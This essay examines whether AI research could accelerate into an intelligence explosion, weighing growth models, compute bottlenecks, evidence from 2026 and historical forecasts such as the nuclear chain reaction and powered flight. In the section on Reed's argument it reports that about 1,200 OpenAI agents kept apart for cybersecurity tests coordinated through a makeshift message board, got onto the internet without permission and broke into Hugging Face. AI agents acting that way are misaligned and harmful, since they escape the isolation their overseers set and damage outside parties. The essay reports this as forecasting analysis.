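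Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, with AI doing only part of the research. By their figures, research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year, which puts r at 1. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point. On their numbers, progress would accelerate without any extra people or chips if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

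They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff later said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

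This result is less secure than it looks. One estimate they list has AI algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than threefold, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

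### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 to do a day of a human researcher's work. At those rates, automating research would create the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

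Those researchers would want to run experiments, which also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its models. Without more chips, adding many more researchers might not speed up the research much.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the dispute depends on how well thinking can substitute for computing power. If a cleverer researcher can learn from one small experiment what others learn from ten large ones, progress can continue on a fixed stock of chips. But if every advance needs a certain amount of experimenting, however good the ideas are, progress stalls.

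Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. The answer depends largely on whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers already make some useful predictions from very small ones.

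AI companies could test whether computing power is a bottleneck in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI supplying the labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If managers said that doubling either one alone would add 5% but doubling both would add 80%, computing power would be a serious bottleneck.

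Time is another constraint. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Ord argues that the time needed to complete one cycle of the loop matters more than economists' models suggest. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as good as the last, and the first takes 4.5 months. If no generation can take less than a month, progress can become at most 4.5 times as fast, however large r is. Such a minimum would also keep a curve like the one behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling takes less time than the last, from reaching infinity. Ord thinks there is likely to be a minimum, and that growth would then settle into a fast but steady exponential before levelling off.

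### The evidence of 2026

AI now does a large share of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

Those figures don't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work.

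Google DeepMind's experience fits this arithmetic. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the news site Decrypt reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate, though one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

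Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account the following month. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), he did not go as far as claiming that this process runs on its own.

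The two accounts may be compatible. In the growth model, the pace stays constant if research effort rises just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. AI could then be a major reason progress continues without speeding it up. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with the faster release schedule. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of launches is a poor measure of progress. A jump in the internal index that extra chips couldn't explain would be much better evidence.

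Forecasters still disagree about what comes next. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029. Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who called stories of doom unfalsifiable, took part in a debate on 27 November 2026 that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, but a median of 2040 for full automation. If such an explosion would bring full automation with it, this forecast puts about 20% on the next two years and only about 30% on the eleven after that. That would make sense if Erdil thinks the loop will either accelerate soon or be held back by slower inputs, such as chips and data.

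### A kind of AI that nobody has invented

All these estimates are based on the kind of AI that exists today. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that large language models will never lead to superintelligence, but that a quite different learning algorithm eventually will. He guesses that once this new approach is clearly relevant to human-level AI, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research, and he expects this stage to last at most two years. He reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years to cross the same gap.

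If Byrnes is right, r hardly matters. Good's machine has to improve itself repeatedly, whereas Byrnes thinks the last stretch of research is easy enough for a few humans to complete. AI help would only shorten a period that was already short.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. We have only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the whole body, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets, all with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has found. Language models become impressive early because they imitate human writing, but an AI built on this core would have to work everything out for itself. Most of the effort would therefore come before the AI impressed anyone. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and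 very little more to go far beyond it.

The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that the last stretch of research is short. Byrnes can't think of anything that would slow researchers down at that stage. As with the bear tracks in the snow, how much weight this deserves depends on how good the search was, and it is hard to foresee problems with a machine that nobody knows how to build. Byrnes also expects the new AI to need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. A reader objected that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take thousands of times as much memory as such a card has, although the comparison is very rough.

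Another objection is that if such a profitable idea existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes agrees that long-overlooked breakthroughs are rare but mentions a few, including wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Byrnes also pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, but the example still shows that an important idea can go undiscovered for a very long time. However, Byrnes had expected language models to remain research aids, like Google or programming tools, and AI's recent record in mathematics makes that much less plausible. AI might find the new algorithm too, though Byrnes says this would hardly change what happens afterwards.

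To make the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years testable, Byrnes would have to say exactly when the counting starts. It might start when an AI that never learned by imitating human text first does intellectual work that people pay for. But Byrnes thinks superintelligence could arrive within the same week, so the result might come too late to be useful. The claim about language models can be tested earlier. Byrnes predicts that they will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If one did, there would be much less reason to expect that superintelligence requires a new invention.

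### Better at research but not at everything else

The growth model also leaves out a step, from very efficient AI research to AI that is better than humans at nearly everything. Its variable A measures the quality of software, usually its efficiency, so, as Ord points out, the result is an "efficiency explosion" and not yet an intelligence explosion.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research won't be enough to produce superintelligence. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects that automated researchers confined to a data centre would produce systems that score ever higher on tests but perform disappointingly in the outside world.

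Reed's argument begins with the claim that AI needs practice to get good at almost anything. Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself, and the internet is full of programs. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice, so training on it is like teaching a chess computer with commentary instead of games. Making AI learn more from each example doesn't help with these jobs, because the internet has no examples of the work itself.

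Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because the AI researchers couldn't tell whether success in a simulation was real. Automatic graders are unreliable even in programming, where software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that the graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as what customers will choose to buy. Reed spends weeks planning for *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, and finds the plans nearly worthless within five minutes of play.

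Humans cope with unfamiliar situations by learning as they go, so automated researchers might invent an AI that does this extremely well and masters new jobs soon after leaving the data centre. Reed replies that the researchers couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems. This reply is the weakest part of the argument. A data centre can hold thousands of games, programming languages and branches of mathematics, and researchers can keep some back as tests. An algorithm that quickly learned all of those might still fail at running a company, but its success would be some evidence that it could.

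Reed's argument is also less reassuring about a takeover than about superintelligence in general, because an AI can practise some dangerous skills on computers alone. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be doing cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI companies' customers also already use AI for many kinds of work, which provides some of the practice that Reed considers necessary.

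Cunningham and colleagues' model shows what would have to be measured, because it separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop, so they could accelerate while the broad ones lag behind. For example, suppose each doubling of A adds 10 points to an AI's score on a programming test, but on a test of running a shop, the first doubling adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on. However large r is, the shop score will never rise by more than 20 points in total.

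To make the argument testable, Reed would have to name some skills in advance and say how little they should improve without real-world practice. Researchers could then invent a complicated new board game for each generation of AI and count how many games it needs to play before it can beat good human players. Suppose the first generation needs 1,000 games. If later generations, improved only inside the data centre, needed 100 and then 10, that would be good evidence against Reed's reply about learning on the job. If they still needed about 1,000 even as their scores on standard tests kept rising, that would be good evidence for Reed's view.

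## The nuclear chain reaction: a prediction made before its mechanism was found

Byrnes hesitantly included nuclear chain reactions among the breakthroughs that people overlooked for a long time. People who think we can foresee an outcome without knowing its mechanism also often cite them. Scientists discussed releasing atomic energy for more than 35 years before anyone found a reaction that could do it on a large scale. We have good records of what physicists knew at each date, so we can ask how confident they should have been.

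### Energy without a trigger

In 1902 the chemist Frederick Soddy drew attention to the enormous energy that radioactive substances give off. The next year he called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", possibly waiting for a suitable detonator. He had good evidence for the energy, since Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde had just found that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery, shows that Soddy also saw that radioactive substances lacked the mechanism by which each reacting part of a chemical explosive sets off its neighbours. When one radioactive atom breaks up, the others are unaffected.

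In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), people learn to release atomic energy at will, and "atomic bombs" destroy the world's great cities in a war set in 1956. Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, said in April 1914 that such control did not then seem at all promising.

By the early 1920s, physicists could use Einstein's equation E = mc² and precise measurements of atomic weights to calculate how much energy a nuclear reaction would release. The chemist Francis Aston worked out that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive a large liner across the Atlantic and back, though nobody could yet carry out this reaction.

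In 1932, James Chadwick identified the neutron, which has no electric charge and can therefore enter a nucleus without being repelled. The same year, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experiment would use about six million times as much energy as it released.

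### "Moonshine" and Szilard's idea

That inefficiency prompted Rutherford's famous remark of 11 September 1933. According to the Times report reprinted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he called the process a very poor way of producing energy and said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Badash and colleagues quote a more careful version, limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. Two days later, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) left out that qualification and told readers in New Zealand that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

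Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a way round the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. The reaction would produce its own projectiles, so it would not need a wasteful beam.

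Suppose each neutron leads, on average, to *k* neutrons in the next round. After *n* rounds, one neutron has become *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.9, the reaction dies out, and 100 starting neutrons lead to about 1,000 in total. If *k* is 2, about 81 rounds are enough to reach the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. A smaller lump has a lower *k* because neutrons escape from it more easily. The condition that *k* must exceed 1 turned a vague question into one that people could test, like the condition that *r* must exceed 1 for AI research to accelerate.

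Szilard knew what the element had to do, but not which element would do it, or whether any would. He told this story on tape in 1960, but Badash and colleagues give a different order of events. In their account, he first proposed a chain of protons and alpha particles (helium nuclei) to Rutherford, who was so unimpressed that Szilard said he had been thrown out of the office. He thought of neutrons only afterwards. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had a similar idea. In 1934 he said that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

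### A patent without a working element

Szilard began filing patent applications in March 1934. They described the chain reaction and the critical size it would need, and he later assigned the key patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His main candidate was beryllium, which turned out to be stable. It had seemed to have enough spare energy to break apart because the published mass of helium was wrong. As with Watson's holes in RNA, he had filled in a missing step incorrectly. The first application also listed uranium and thorium as having spare energy, but Szilard did not know that they could split in two.

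Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements, and thought £2,000 would pay for it. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. Few physicists were interested, so the failure to find a suitable element in these years was weak evidence that none existed.

Meanwhile, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) explains that they thought they were making new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack soon pointed out that they hadn't ruled out uranium breaking into large pieces, but Fermi didn't follow this up.

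Physicists had a theoretical reason for ignoring the possibility that uranium could split. The standard picture was that an incoming neutron knocks out a small cluster of particles and leaves the rest of the nucleus undisturbed. If that were true, uranium would be 10⁴⁵³ times less likely to split into equal halves than to emit an alpha particle. But the picture was wrong, because the neutron's energy spreads through the whole nucleus, which can wobble like a drop of liquid and break in two.

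By 1938 Szilard was looking for elements in which neutrons produced more kinds of radioactivity than expected. Uranium should have looked promising, because researchers in Berlin had found at least nine kinds of decay in it that they struggled to explain, but Szilard was studying indium. When indium failed too, he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December to withdraw his patent. The next day, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted a paper reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons had produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy.

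### Fermi's "remote possibility"

Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result over Christmas. The uranium nucleus was splitting in two and releasing about 200 million electron volts. Frisch named the process fission. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons each fission released.

When Szilard heard the news in January, he thought fission very likely released neutrons. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi, who had moved to New York, that the subject should be kept secret because it might lead to bombs. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction could of course be made. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

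*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats "Nuts!" as Fermi's opinion of chain reactions. The historical sources are less clear. Badash and colleagues take the remark as a reply to the request for secrecy, which went against the tradition of publishing openly. Fermi had also thought of the chain reaction independently and had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington.

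Szilard may not have been much more confident. In a letter of August 1939, he wrote that in January he had realised there was "a remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium. He later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could therefore have disagreed about what to do even if both had put the probability at 10 per cent.

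On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Experiments in New York and Paris soon gave averages of 2 to 3.5 per fission, and the correct figure is about 2.5. But a working reactor also had to keep enough of those neutrons from escaping or being absorbed without causing fission. Szilard and Fermi thought a mixture of uranium and water would work until George Placzek showed them that the water would absorb too many. Fermi's team used very pure graphite to slow the neutrons instead, and on 2 December 1942 they ran the first reactor, in Chicago.

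The gap in the argument changed several times along the way:

| Date | What physicists knew | What they didn't know | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Atoms contain enormous energy | Any way to release it quickly | Unnamed mechanism |
| Late 1933 | A chain of neutrons could sustain itself in the right element | Whether such an element exists | Stated but untested premise |
| 1934–1938 | Several elements might work | Which of them does, if any | Choice among routes |
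| January 1939 | Uranium splits and releases energy | How many neutrons come out | Unmeasured quantity |
| April 1939 | Each fission releases two or more neutrons | How many reach other uranium nuclei and split them | Unmeasured quantity |

### What the odds should have been

In September 1933, someone who had thought of Szilard's idea might have given a 20% chance that a suitable element existed and was available, and a 25% chance that, if so, people would find it and get it to work within ten years. That puts the chance of achieving a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in that time at 5%, or perhaps 7% with an allowance for routes nobody had thought of. These figures are only rough judgments, because hindsight influences any estimate made now.

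Without a deadline, a probability near 50% would have been reasonable. The energy was certainly there, and no known law prevented its release. Rutherford's figures were strong evidence against using proton beams but had little bearing on other methods. Other experts disagreed about the prospects at the time. Rabi supported Rutherford, while Ernest Lawrence in California called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship".

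By late January 1939, a chain reaction should have seemed much more likely. Heavy nuclei contain a larger share of neutrons than medium-sized ones, so the fragments of a split uranium nucleus would have neutrons to spare. Robert Oppenheimer at first claimed to have proved that fission was impossible, but within minutes of seeing the evidence he suggested that it should also release neutrons. Still, the fragments might have lost their surplus by turning neutrons into protons, and uranium might have absorbed too many neutrons without splitting. A 70% chance of enough neutrons, and a 50% chance of a workable arrangement if so, would give a 35% chance of a chain reaction. A bomb was less likely, since it also needed a very fast reaction and probably a rare form of uranium that was hard to separate.

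Fermi's 10% therefore looks low, especially if he meant only the chance that neutrons would come out. But one result isn't enough to show that he was bad at estimating. The outcome was 3.5 times as likely under the 35% estimate as under his. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right should end up about 78% confident in the higher one.

Frisch doubted that a chain reaction was possible because he thought that if fission released enough neutrons, the world's uranium deposits could not still exist. Others may have shared this reason. Rutherford had once reassured a friend with a similar argument, writing that if such disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* criticizes people for inventing this argument to defend Fermi. There seems to be no evidence that Fermi used it, but other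 physicists of the time did.

The stability of natural deposits is weak evidence that nobody could build a reactor, because engineers can purify and arrange materials in ways that hardly ever occur in nature. Suppose there is an 80% chance that natural deposits would be stable if engineers could build a reactor, and that they would certainly be stable if nobody could. Seeing stable deposits should then lower a 50% estimate that a reactor is possible only to 44%.

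### The dispute over the lesson

Toby Ord uses the case in *The Precipice*, as does Yudkowsky in an essay on whether there will be a clear warning before human-level AI. Both argue that leading experts can dismiss a technology shortly before it arrives. Ord writes that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning" after Rutherford's speech, though he acknowledges in a footnote that the exact date is uncertain.

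Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agrees with much of their conclusion but thinks the examples support it less clearly than they suggest. He points out that the timing wasn't a coincidence, because Rutherford's pessimism provoked Szilard. One commenter replied that this makes confident dismissals even less reliable, since they can inspire someone to prove the experts wrong. Aird partly agreed.

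He also considers the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible weapon. Around 1930 Rutherford did tell a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country, and in 1936 he said publicly that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities". But he had expressed similar doubts since 1914, and he told the friend he reassured that he slept soundly at night. It seems at least as likely that his doubts were sincere and weakened as the evidence changed. If Jenkin is right, the case is poor evidence about experts' judgment but good evidence that their public statements can mislead.

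Aird's main point about Fermi is that an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. We would need a fair sample of Fermi's forecasts to judge how good they were. The mistake may have been calling 10% "remote", which most people would take to mean a much lower chance.

Several commenters thought this missed the practical point, because 10% was already large enough to act on, a view Rabi shared. One added that experts mislead listeners if they dismiss human-level AI while privately giving it a 10% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a great scientist's first reaction to a radical idea can be a poor guide, though they accept that some possibilities are remote enough to ignore.

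Aird's objection about selection is harder to answer. Ord and Yudkowsky either looked for mistaken forecasts or already knew of some. If experts had confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies and been wrong about only 1% of them, there would still be ten striking mistakes to choose from. Kokotajlo replied that selected examples can be informative if they come from a small group. If nuclear weapons and one other surprise are among the 100 most important inventions, then at least 2% of such inventions took nearly everyone by surprise. That is a reason not to rule out another surprise, but it does not show that one is likely.

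### The predictions that failed

Some other predictions from the same evidence were wrong. Soddy's detonator was supposed to return the whole earth to chaos, and Rutherford joked in 1903 about a wave of disintegration that would turn the globe into helium. Aston mentioned that all the water on earth might explode at once, though he considered this too remote to take seriously. In the late 1920s the physicist Robert Millikan dismissed such fears and declared humanity "powerless to do any titanic physical damage". He was right that people could not destroy the planet, but he was wrong to rule out damage on the scale of a city.

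In 1903, nobody could have told from the amount of energy alone which of these disasters was possible, because that depended on the mechanism. Ordinary rock and water can't sustain a chain reaction, and hardly anything else can. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that made the first reactor work, is the only common natural material that sustains one with slow neutrons, and it makes up just 0.7% of natural uranium. Its half-life is about 700 million years. If it had been 70 million, practically no uranium-235 would have survived from the formation of the earth, and Szilard's search could have failed even though his reasoning was just as good.

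The case shows that a sound general argument can come before its mechanism is found. It can't show how often such arguments succeed, because people remember this one for its success. Not every argument with a missing step is like Szilard's, which gave a condition that an experiment could check. In 1903, Soddy knew only of a large source of power and had no account of what might release it, so he had little basis for judging a bomb, which was later built, more plausible than an exploding planet. An AI risk argument that goes straight from great intelligence to catastrophe is closer to Soddy's position.

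## Other technologies predicted without a known mechanism: successes and failures

Forecasters have also predicted other technologies without knowing the mechanism, based on other kinds of evidence. Some could point to an existence proof, something that already does the job. Birds, for example, showed that flight was possible. Others had a measured trend to extend, or knew that many well-funded people were looking for the mechanism. If such evidence matters, forecasts that have it should be more accurate than forecasts that don't.

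### Birds and flying machines

In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), the English baronet George Cayley wrote that he felt "perfectly confident" that people would soon travel by air with their families and goods, at 20 to 100 miles an hour. He had measured birds and found that a rook has about one square foot of wing for each pound of weight and glides at about 35 feet per second. Cayley calculated that 200 square feet of wing would hold up a man and machine weighing 200 pounds at that speed, if something pulled them forward with a force of about 21 pounds. He lacked a "first mover", an engine with more power for its weight than muscles have.

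Cayley's own figures show how big that gap was. Pulling with 21 pounds at 35 feet per second takes 735 foot-pounds per second, or about 1.3 horsepower, so one horsepower would hold up about 150 pounds. Cayley thought a light one-horsepower steam engine would weigh 153 to 163 pounds with an hour's fuel and water, so it could not quite have lifted itself. A flatter wing angle would have needed less power, and he also mentioned an engine that burned oil of tar and could weigh as little as 50 pounds. An engine of that general kind, burning petrol, powered the Wright brothers' first flights in December 1903, 94 years after Cayley wrote "soon".

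Cayley also relied on the example of a Viennese watchmaker called Degen, who had supposedly raised himself into the air with strapped-on wings. The published reports left out the balloon that carried most of Degen's weight, so his ascent did not show that heavier-than-air flight was possible, though birds still did.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb also looked at birds, but he concluded that a flying machine able to carry a man would need "some new metal or some new force". In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it 2³ = 8 times as heavy but gives it only 2² = 4 times the wing area. The smallest machines would therefore fly first and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Even the condor, which weighs much less than a man, was said to have trouble flying after a large meal.

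The geometry is right, but the lift from each square foot of wing grows with the square of the speed. A machine with every dimension doubled needs twice as much lift per square foot, so it has to fly about 1.4 times as fast. If drag stays in proportion to weight, it also needs about 1.4 times as much power per pound. Greater size therefore makes flight harder but not impossible, and the added difficulty is in the engine, the part Cayley had already identified.

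Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a second objection, which Newcomb published on 22 October 1903. Since only speed keeps an aeroplane up, he didn't see how the pilot could stop without falling, and he didn't think any inventor had proposed a workable answer, even on paper. Newcomb mistook a step he didn't know about for one that nobody could supply. The Wrights flew eight weeks later and had already been landing gliders for years. Before them, Cayley had watched an unmanned glider sail down from a hilltop to the plain below.

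He also claimed to have shown that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* mentioned this claim only a few years later, after Atwood had flown from St. Louis to New York.

Wilbur Wright's famous pessimism is a different sort of mistake, because in both of his own accounts he doubted when people would fly but not that they could. His exact words are uncertain. In a later account quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, he recalled predicting in 1901 that men would fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". In a 1908 speech that Aviation Quotations reproduces, he remembered saying 50 years. The "thousand years" version comes from his brother Orville's memory. The brothers had started from the belief, quoted by American Heritage, that nothing about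 a bird's flight "could not be built on a larger scale".

The 1901 glider discouraged Wilbur Wright because it produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. This was partly because they used an old figure for air pressure, Smeaton's coefficient, that was too high. Cayley's experiments had put it about a fifth lower in 1809. Birds gave people good reason to expect human flight, but didn't help them predict when it would happen. Cayley expected it most of a century too early, and in 1901 Wilbur thought it was still decades away, though he flew two years later.

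### Chip targets that nobody knew how to meet

The semiconductor industry has deliberately made forecasts with missing mechanisms. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), written by 839 experts, set out what chips would have to look like over the next 15 years for progress to continue at its usual pace. It coloured a target red if no known solution could be manufactured. So many targets turned red at around the same time that people called that point the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition had expected the wall in 2005, and the 2001 edition brought that forward to as early as 2003.

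The experts distinguished two kinds of red target. They expected the industry to meet the first kind, perhaps late, though they had little confidence in any current proposal. They thought it would never meet the second kind, either because it would find a way around them or because progress would stop. They also warned that it would be a serious mistake to read every number as "on the road to sure implementation".

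Here is how some of the 2001 figures compare with what happened:

| Item | Expected in 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New insulating material to reduce leaking current | Around 2005 | In production in 2007 |
| Transistors of a new shape, such as the FinFET | About 2007 | In production in 2011 |
| Half-pitch (half the spacing of the finest wiring) | 22 nanometres in 2016 | 18 nanometres in 2020, 12 in 2023 |
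| Physical gate length (a dimension of the transistor's switch) | 9 nanometres in 2016 | About 34 nanometres in phones of that period |
| Clock speed | 6.7 GHz in 2007 | Under 5 GHz in 2007 |

The half-pitch record is the most impressive. The 2001 targets shrink by about 30% every three years, and extending them at that rate gives 18 nanometres in late 2017 and 12 in 2021. *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE* (Frazzoli, 2020) reports that the most advanced chips of 2020 had a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. After nearly two decades, the industry was therefore two or three years behind schedule and about 17 years past the supposed wall.

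At first, chipmakers were ahead of schedule. Semiconductor Digest noted that they reached 130 nanometres in 2001, a year early, and by then expected to reach 100 nanometres in 2003. An early American roadmap reproduced in *International Technology Roadmaps* had forecast that size for 2007.

Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, says the industry achieved all the technical goals that the roadmap set in 1998. Gargini chairs the roadmap's successor, so he has an interest in this verdict, and it leaves out the delays. The new insulator came about two years late and the new transistor shape about four. Companies waited even longer for extreme ultraviolet light, which prints finer patterns. The engineering association IEEE (2020) says it had been on roadmaps since 2001 and was "finally" in high-volume use.

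Chipmakers missed the 2001 target for gate length. The trade blog SemiWiki put the gate length at about 34 nanometres in phone chips labelled "14 nm" or "16 nm", nearly four times the target. Chipmakers still fitted more transistors onto each chip, so this was one of the targets they worked around.

These forecasts had two advantages that most others lack. Researchers had often proposed a solution before anybody needed it, as Gargini says of the FinFET, so the remaining problem was how to manufacture it. The forecasters could also help make their predictions come true, because companies and governments used the red cells to decide what research to fund. A roadmap can guide those decisions without being right about every date. The National Academies, which advise the American government, say more generally that a forecast doesn't necessarily have to be accurate to be successful.

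### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, had the same experts and money behind it, and an equally good trend. Design & Reuse reported that the 1999 roadmap projected speeds of 4.15 GHz in 2005. The 2001 table, which Kahng (2002) reproduces, raised that to 5.2 GHz and projected 6.7 GHz for 2007. Within a few years, clock speeds had nearly stopped rising.

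The cause was heat. A processor uses more power when it switches faster and when its voltage is higher. For decades each new generation of smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, which kept the heat under control. But at very low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is switched off, so voltages could not keep falling. According to Gargini, an Intel processor of 2003 reached the practical limit of 115 to 130 watts. Frazzoli writes that engineers then had to restrict either the speed or the number of transistors, and they restricted the speed.

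The LessWrong comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* traces engineers' knowledge of the leak to a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and colleagues, who said explicitly that this property would not improve as transistors shrank. Yet the roadmap's list of reasons clock speeds might slow down didn't include the limit on power until 2007. That year's edition started from 4.7 GHz and cut expected growth from about 17% a year to 8%. Even 8% would have given nearly 13 GHz by 2020, when processors were still running at a few gigahertz.

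It isn't clear how much of this was bad forecasting, since the numbers were partly targets. Dennard told the comment's author that he couldn't say how much was wishful thinking, but that betting against Moore's law "was often a losing game". That was a sensible rule for the number of transistors, but it failed for clock speed because heat became a limit.

### Molecular assemblers and fusion power

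In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted "assemblers", machines that would build almost any stable structure by placing molecules one at a time. He argued that no law of physics forbids this and that cells already do something like it. Their ribosomes are programmable machines that make proteins by joining small molecules in a specified order.

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that ribosomes and enzymes work without them. In their final exchange, in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and that nobody makes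 steel or silicon chips that way. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

Both had a point. The ribosome shows that machines can assemble molecules to order, but it shows this only for the ribosome's kind of assembly, with its materials and in its surroundings. Newcomb's condor was a similar case, in which it was unclear how much an example from nature showed about what people could build. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, but biologists now routinely design new proteins, which Drexler had proposed as a first step.

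That isn't a clean test, because few people tried. Governments began spending heavily on "nanotechnology" around 2000, but most of the money went to other work. Gargini recalls early talk of transistors that would build themselves from the bottom up, and says much of the funding ended up helping chipmakers improve ordinary transistors.

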